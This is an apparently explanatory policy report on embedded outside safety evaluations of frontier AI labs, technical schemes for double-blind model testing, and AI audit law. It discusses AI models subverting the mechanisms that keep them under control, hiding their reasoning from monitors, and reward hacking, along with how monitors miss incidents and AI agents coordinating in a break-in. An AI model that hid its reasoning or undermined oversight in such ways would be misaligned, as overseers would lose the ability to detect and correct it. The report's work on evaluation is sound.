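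On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

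OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It published shared protocols on matters such as how to settle disputes and when assessors may publish.

| Evaluator and company | Task and timing | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six, announced in October | Employee-like, including internal tools | METR's reports, from which Anthropic can redact non-public information |
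| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing four claims about whether models undermine oversight | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
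| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internals of models, studied with Goodfire's own software | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

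**Apollo's task** is the most ambitious of the four at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's version of the plan breaks this into four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring subversion out.
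3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Apollo needs good evidence on all four claims to reach a confident overall conclusion, because the claims support each other. A clean record in internal use (claim 3) means little if the model could have hidden its reasoning (claim 4), and good behaviour in tests (claim 2) is less reassuring if training rewarded the opposite (claim 1).

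**METR's task at OpenAI** is narrower, but METR has more freedom within it. It will examine one very large reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, setting its own priorities and designing its own experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

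Goodfire's task is the least like an independent evaluation. OpenAI said the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but under this agreement Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly tried to buy, is closer to a supplier than to an independent evaluator.

Transluce's task is to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then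 to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

That route meets part of the Forum's third condition, because an evaluator can reach board members without going through management. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so no outside body can overrule the company the way a European approval authority can overrule a carmaker.

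Transluce's terms fall short of the Forum's conditions in other ways. They don't mention protection from retaliation, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter eight weeks earlier. Accepting less was defensible for a six-week pilot, especially as OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. But if the most prominent supporters of the minimum conditions will work without them, other developers have less reason to offer them.

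### Redaction rights and the question of a veto

OpenAI has no general veto over unwelcome findings. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI had more control over METR's earlier pre-release reports.

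But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even results that contain no trade secrets. It will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell the company and the Safety and Security Committee, which will get the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public.

The restriction is also unfortunate because it stops Transluce from telling the public what it finds when it investigates the dangers models might pose before release, and those dangers are a large part of the case for working inside a company.

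*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that the company can require redactions. Both accounts are correct, and METR's first report from the arrangement shows how the two terms work together in practice.

METR published that report on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the team's access. It assesses how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for the people responsible for checking it. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to that point.

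According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching those conclusions, explaining that it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

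Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. A report on how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would defeat much of the purpose of the assessment. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. Outsiders can't see what it removed, so they can't tell which redactions were made for safety and which protected its lead.

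The missing evidence matters more here because it was hard to interpret. METR reports that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Readers lose little by relying on a competent evaluator's summary when the evidence is clear, but when experts could reasonably disagree, other experts would want to weigh the evidence themselves, and here they can't.

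As an important safeguard, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. The report also includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. These disclosures give readers a rough idea of how much they must take on trust, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

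Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list questions it could not answer. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected the results. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

An evaluator's right to report refused access is important. Suppose an evaluator asks OpenAI for the logs of five models and gets two, both clean. A report that says only "we found no misbehaviour in the logs we examined" is true but misleading. If it adds that OpenAI refused access to the other three, readers can draw their own conclusions, and the company faces consequences for refusing. The right is less useful when an evaluator doesn't know that a relevant record exists and so never asks for it. This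 is one practical reason to give evaluators an employee's freedom to look around.

A company can also control findings by delaying their publication. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure periods, which are reasonable while it fixes a weakness. But without a fixed limit, a company could leave a difficult problem unfixed and the finding unpublished indefinitely.

### What employees may tell evaluators

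Employees often know things that aren't written down, such as which test everyone ignores or why a team switched off an alarm. Apollo may use what employees tell it to guide its work, but it can't publish information based on these conversations unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of the monitors was off for two weeks. Apollo can check the monitoring records for a gap and report any it finds. If it doesn't have access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

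Such a rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement from the company carries more weight than a casual remark and would be more damaging if it were false. But OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and in a small team it may be obvious who. The rule also does more harm when the evaluator has little access to documents, because it then has fewer ways to establish facts for itself.

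OpenAI also controls many of the conversations between assessors and its employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, NPR reports. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

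These rules came soon after a dispute over what OpenAI's staff had told the evaluator METR. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

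OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality. A developer that can't control its confidential information will give fewer outsiders access, and an unauthorised disclosure can do harm even if the employee meant well. But a technical contact's job is to give evaluators information, and the line between helping an investigation and saying too much may not be obvious at the time. Who was right depends largely on what the researchers shared and whether they had permission to share it.

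Whatever the answer, the dismissals probably made OpenAI employees less candid with evaluators. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR has good reason to say as little as possible to its staff, even in an approved conversation. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this conclusion is no surprise, but the incident does expose a gap in the Forum's conditions, which call for protecting evaluators from retaliation but don't cover the employees who talk to them.

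### Staff approval, money and future jobs

OpenAI may screen Transluce's embedded staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to do this before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use the screening to keep out a persistent critic, since a company can easily describe someone who has published embarrassing findings as a confidentiality risk. If that happened, Transluce could presumably send someone else, but it might also learn to propose people OpenAI is unlikely to object to.

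An evaluator who spends four months on site beside OpenAI's researchers may come to share their assumptions and hope to work for the company. The Forum's letter requires evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest but, unlike OpenAI's protocols, doesn't include a cooling-off period.

Anthropic has also set criteria for independence. Its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which declines payment for its evaluations, seems to meet these criteria fairly easily, although it depends on Anthropic for access.

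Accenture is a harder case. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which is probably easier when they trust the leading models. The Forum's first condition is that an embedded evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with the developer, so a consulting firm that also worked with Anthropic on client projects could fail it even if its evaluations were excellent. But Accenture knows how companies use AI, which could help it find failures that a small research group would not think to look for. It is also so large that losing Anthropic's goodwill wouldn't threaten its survival.

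Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. The field has perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, and even 400 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost only $200 million a year. The money could relieve the shortage of capable evaluators, but it could also leave much of the field dependent on one developer and its partner. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

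### The argument over OpenAI's programme

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly accept that it is better than what came before. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger. Korbak was harsher after his dismissal, calling the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

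Ahmad answered that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for testing important safety claims. A company spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Both replies are reasonable defences of a pilot, but neither shows that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to most colleagues, and Transluce also says its access falls short of an employee's, so there is little left to dispute. It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept the more modest promises it made in November.

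In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during talks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

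Chen's word "initial" could mean that OpenAI always planned to start small and add more later, which would fit the plan for Apollo to work in two stages. But the resources OpenAI listed in November were explicitly for the first stage, and they included selected "public and unreleased models", in the plural, along with training checkpoints, monitoring systems and researchers. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was less than OpenAI had announced. In the reported reply, Chen did not say what access OpenAI intended to give.

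Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo, arguing that the access was too limited to assess Apollo's four claims. This seems right if the access covered only part of one model's training. Such access could provide some evidence about whether training rewarded subversion (claim 1), but hardly any about how models behaved while staff used them (claim 3).

Even the evidence about training would be weak. Suppose training has five parts, and each independently has a 10% chance of rewarding subversion. If Apollo checks one part and finds nothing, the chance that at least one of the other four does so is still

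1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

compared with 41% before it looked. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows how little a clean result from one part can say about the whole.

Apollo had also said before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It accepted the terms anyway, but complained that the actual access was narrower than agreed. Talks between Apollo and OpenAI were continuing on 5 December.

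Apollo put its future access at risk by complaining publicly in the middle of an assessment. The complaint could also hurt OpenAI. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can host outside organisations instead. That argument is harder to make if those organisations say they can't do the job, particularly while Congress is considering bills that would place evaluators inside AI companies.

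### Turning access into evidence

More access would not be enough on its own. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have agreed to let evaluators in. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

An evaluator with an employee's badge could read documents for four months and produce only an impression that the staff seem careful. An evaluation counts as evidence only if it could show that a claim is false. OpenAI's focus on specific safety claims helps with this, although it can also serve as a reason to narrow access. For instance, one clear counterexample would disprove the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use."

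Finding no counterexample proves much less than finding one. Even if every record Apollo checked were clean, the rule of three would only give an upper limit on how often subversion occurs, and it assumes that Apollo would recognise every case it saw. An honest report would give the number of records checked, how Apollo chose them and how often its method catches examples planted to test it.

Repeating a test is harder inside a company than outside it. Other researchers can rerun a published test on a public model, but they can't visit OpenAI to check Transluce's reading of a confidential transcript, though a second embedded evaluator could. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different tasks, so they can examine more issues, but other teams can confirm fewer of their findings.

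When two searches overlap, comparing their results can help estimate how many incidents both missed. METR's task at OpenAI, for example, is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Suppose that the monitors flagged 20 incidents in a set of records, and that METR searched the same records without seeing the flags and also found 20, including 10 that the monitors had flagged. METR would have found half of the incidents that the monitors caught. If it finds half of all incidents, the total is about 40. The two searches together found 30, so about 10 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

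The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. If METR and the monitors both detect obvious misbehaviour and both miss a model that hides its reasoning, their findings will mostly overlap, and the estimated number of missed incidents will be too low. METR would therefore need methods that differ from OpenAI's, and enough access to use them.

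## Technical ways to test a system without revealing its secrets

Evaluators who work inside a company still run their tests on its machines, and the company has to trust them with whatever they see there. Engineers have been developing a stricter arrangement, in which an evaluator's hidden tests run on a developer's hidden model and each side learns only a result that both agreed to release. For example, an evaluator with 1,000 secret questions about dangerous viruses could learn that a model gave 12 harmful answers without showing the developer the questions or holding a copy of the model.

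### What each side needs to hide and to know

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, set out the requirements formally. The model's owner has some information it wants to keep private, Pₘ, and the evaluator needs some information from the owner, Rₑ. They have a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need information that a model's owner guards, such as the weights, to study the model's internals. The evaluator has private information too, and the problem is mutual if the owner needs any of it.

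The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer doesn't need to read the test questions. But it does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and keeping data secure, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as a type of information, which is useful because technology can sometimes provide an assurance without revealing the material behind it.

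A developer could record questions sent through its API, so the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for deeper access also protected only the developer.

However, hiding test methods from the developer can make an audit less effective. In 2023 Anthropic wrote, after an audit by the group now called METR, that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead share more about its model, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what it already knows. Hidden tests probably make most sense for fixed sets of questions, but the developer's help may matter more than secrecy when evaluators are looking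 for unknown faults.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | The evaluator's staff and tests, and the developer's files and machines | Findings that the developer has cleared | The developer can record the tests, and people remember what they read |
| Secure enclave | An encrypted model, encrypted tests, and code that both sides have approved | The agreed result and a signed statement of what software ran | Flaws in the hardware or in the approved code |
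| Zero-knowledge proof | The model, a published fingerprint of it, and the tests | The answers or score, with a proof that anyone can check | The developer sees the tests, and proofs take a long time to produce |

### Secure rooms

In a secure room, evaluators work on machines that the developer controls and leave with only their notes. Contracts and supervision provide most of the protection. Technology can help a little, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the machines. Apollo Research has proposed such a limit for evaluators who need to read a model's reasoning in bulk. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, evaluators could still take their notes out, but copying a 680-gigabyte model would take almost two years.

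Secure rooms suit open-ended work. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the AI agents had used, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). No outsider could have written a program to do this in advance, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the transcripts contained.

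Goyal and colleagues report that the agreement still limited the investigation to seven questions and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were hosting evaluators, so it is evidently feasible for a few trusted groups. But on-site evaluation does little to protect the evaluator's tests from the developer, which owns the machines that process them.

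A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the tests, run the evaluation and report the result. This would need no new technology. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary with their secrets.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents are encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read them. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a temporary key encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and disappears when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a separate, private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

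Attestation uses the signing key to prove what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

Chip makers designed enclaves for a single customer who doesn't trust a cloud company. Two parties who don't trust each other can also use an enclave if they both first approve the program it runs. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer by each sending their bank balance to a program that outputs only the answer and then deletes everything.

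An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret too. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. This lets the evaluator approve code it can't fully read.

One evaluation goes like this:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
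2. The chip hashes the software and signs the list of hashes.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The signed statement includes a random number that the party has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends its encrypted questions and grading code. Only this enclave has the key to decrypt them.
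5. Each party reviews the other's code, except for the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions in its protected memory, runs the test and computes the score.
7. The enclave sends the score to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The enclave can also sign the score, so anyone can detect a later change. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system that signs every response this way.

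The protection fails if the chip's secret keys leak, or if the chip maker and the cloud company work together to break it. It is probably more likely to fail because the parties approve code carelessly. For example, if the grading code can return a "score" several million digits long, an evaluator could use it to smuggle out part of the model. The parties therefore have to check what the system is allowed to output as carefully as what they load into it.

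### Enclave pilots in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source software PySyft for this kind of joint computation, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

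The trial protected no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The researcher who ran the test could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. The auditing institute AVERI, led by Miles Brundage, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators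 could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

AVERI, which took no payment, decrypted and graded the responses itself outside the enclave, then gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score for the model, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed.

In the announcement, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state flatly that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more careful, and describes three gaps:

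- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of it, and the tool could not check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

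Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. The trial probably protected well against the prompts leaking accidentally into training data, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Using another company's cloud would help, although Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The enclave would have to cover the whole cluster, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next goal.

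Encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, which is minor compared with the legal agreements and code review that take up most of the effort. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, a Google cloud service for phone apps. That review did not cover the underlying confidential computing platform. Evaluators could share the cost of such a review if they all used the same software and it rarely changed.

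Governments are also interested in these methods. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on them, but it did not announce a test of any particular model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes how a developer could use one. The developer first publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the model's weights. When it later runs the model on a question, it returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

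Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Let X be the input, with a rows and n columns, W the secret weights, with n rows and b columns, and Y the claimed product. Checking every entry of Y directly takes about a × n × b steps. Wang's method instead picks a random number z and checks a single equation:

Σᵢⱼ z^(ib+j) Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ z^(ib) Xᵢₖ) × (Σⱼ z^j Wₖⱼ)

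If Y is correct, the two sides are equal for every z. If even one entry is wrong, they can be equal for at most ab − 1 values of z. The method draws z from a range so large that a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing. The check takes roughly an + nb steps. For one multiplication in DeepSeek-V3, where a = 24, n = 7,168 and b = 512, that is about 3.8 million steps instead of 88 million.

Even so, a single workstation took about 57 hours (204,138 seconds) to generate the proof for that one multiplication. Checking the proof took a third of a second. With 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 appears to be the largest model anyone has adapted for such proofs, but Wang timed only some of its components and did not report a proof of a complete answer. Wang expects a version that runs on graphics chips to be several orders of magnitude faster.

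Researchers have produced complete proofs for much smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. One run of the model took 388.3 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check. At that speed, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take about four and a half days if each answer required one run.

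The same paper describes a much faster method, which records a run in 5.8 milliseconds and lets a client check it in about 12. But each proof reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, so the method exposes some of what a developer wants to hide. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights secret and saves time by proving each layer separately, so many machines can work at once.

The main difficulty with hidden tests is that the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model to produce the proof. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind therefore protects the developer's model but not the evaluator's questions. An evaluator could use each question only once, but good questions are expensive to write.

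Grading is harder to cover with a proof when the answers are long. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, and a proof can cover that program too. But judging whether a long answer would help someone build a weapon usually takes a person or another AI model, and if a model does it, the proof would also have to cover that model's work.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

A signed score applies to one set of weights, and the developer could deploy different ones. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to do this, because a more cautious model does better in safety tests but a less cautious one may please customers more. The developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it could swap versions without the kind of software Volkswagen needed to recognise emissions tests.

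Published commitments would make it harder for a developer to have one model tested and deploy another. If the evaluator's report gives the hash of the tested model, the developer can later show that its public service runs a model with the same hash. The same commitment can also be used in several audits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to training, has the developer commit to the weights once, on release, and reuse that commitment later.

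Enclaves can already provide this evidence for ordinary services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions are approved. Checking the instructions matters because the same weights can behave quite differently with different instructions or safety filters.

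With zero-knowledge proofs, proving every answer to every customer would be far too slow, but spot checks might be enough. An evaluator posing as an ordinary customer could collect answers and later demand proofs for 300 of them. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of requests, the chance of catching it would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At zkLLM's speed, this would take about 32 hours of proving for a 7-billion-parameter model. The developer must send its answers before learning which ones the evaluator will check.

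Frequent updates make both methods harder to use. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model every week would need weekly tests or a rule for which changes are too small to require retesting.

Even a genuine score can mislead if the developer tested many versions. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If each of 27 unsafe versions had an independent 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 75%. The developer could then release that version with a valid proof that it passed. Readers of a signed score therefore need to know how many other versions the developer tested.

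### Open-ended investigations and unwelcome results

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs work best when everyone knows in advance what calculation to run. But in much of the most useful evaluation, an investigator reads a strange transcript, forms a theory, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on one calculation took nearly 27 minutes. At that rate, approving 20 follow-up experiments would take about nine hours, though later approvals would probably go faster.

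The parties could approve a set of permitted operations instead of a single program. An evaluator could then read or edit a model's activations freely, as long as only short summaries left the enclave. Trask and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future work could use this type of software to hide a model's architecture from the evaluator. But this approach wouldn't help with interviews, or with records that nobody has loaded into the enclave.

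None of these methods makes a developer willing to hear bad news. A company that fears lawsuits or embarrassing headlines has as much reason to fear a score computed in an enclave as any other score, and it can refuse to approve the run. But it can no longer plausibly cite the risk of leaks as a reason to refuse a fixed test of a small finished model, because Google has shown that such a test is possible.

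The parties choose who receives the result before anyone knows it, so in principle they could have the enclave publish the score automatically. A developer could still refuse to take part, but once the test had started, it could not wait to see the score before deciding whether to release it.

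## Legal duties, audit standards and who pays

A developer can decline almost any outside test unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act gives someone outside the company a legal right to examine a frontier model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe their safety work, including any outside testing, but not to give outsiders access to their models.

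### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the right of access to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate "systemic risk", a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an API or deeper technical access, including to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

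The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, which may help explain why its meetings with Anthropic that spring ended without access to Claude Mythos Preview. A private evaluator benefits from this power only if the AI Office appoints it.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does more for private evaluators. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important because there are so few qualified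 evaluators.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe their three Access Levels correspond to these three standards. On that reading, a signatory could meet the lowest standard without showing an evaluator the model's activations.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. The Code therefore creates demand for outside testing, but the developer sets the selection criteria and picks the evaluators, so no particular evaluator has a right to do it.

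**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and report with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

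SB 53 makes it riskier for developers to invent claims about outside testing, since a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. It also protects certain employees who report such risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't among those recipients, so the law would not obviously have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with METR. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will have effects well beyond the state.

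New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law gives private evaluators a right to test a model. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

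At the federal level, external safety audits rest only on a promise by AI companies. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline is part of the White House's September accord, which is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A deadline for hiring auditors does not settle what they will be allowed to see.

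### The bills in Congress

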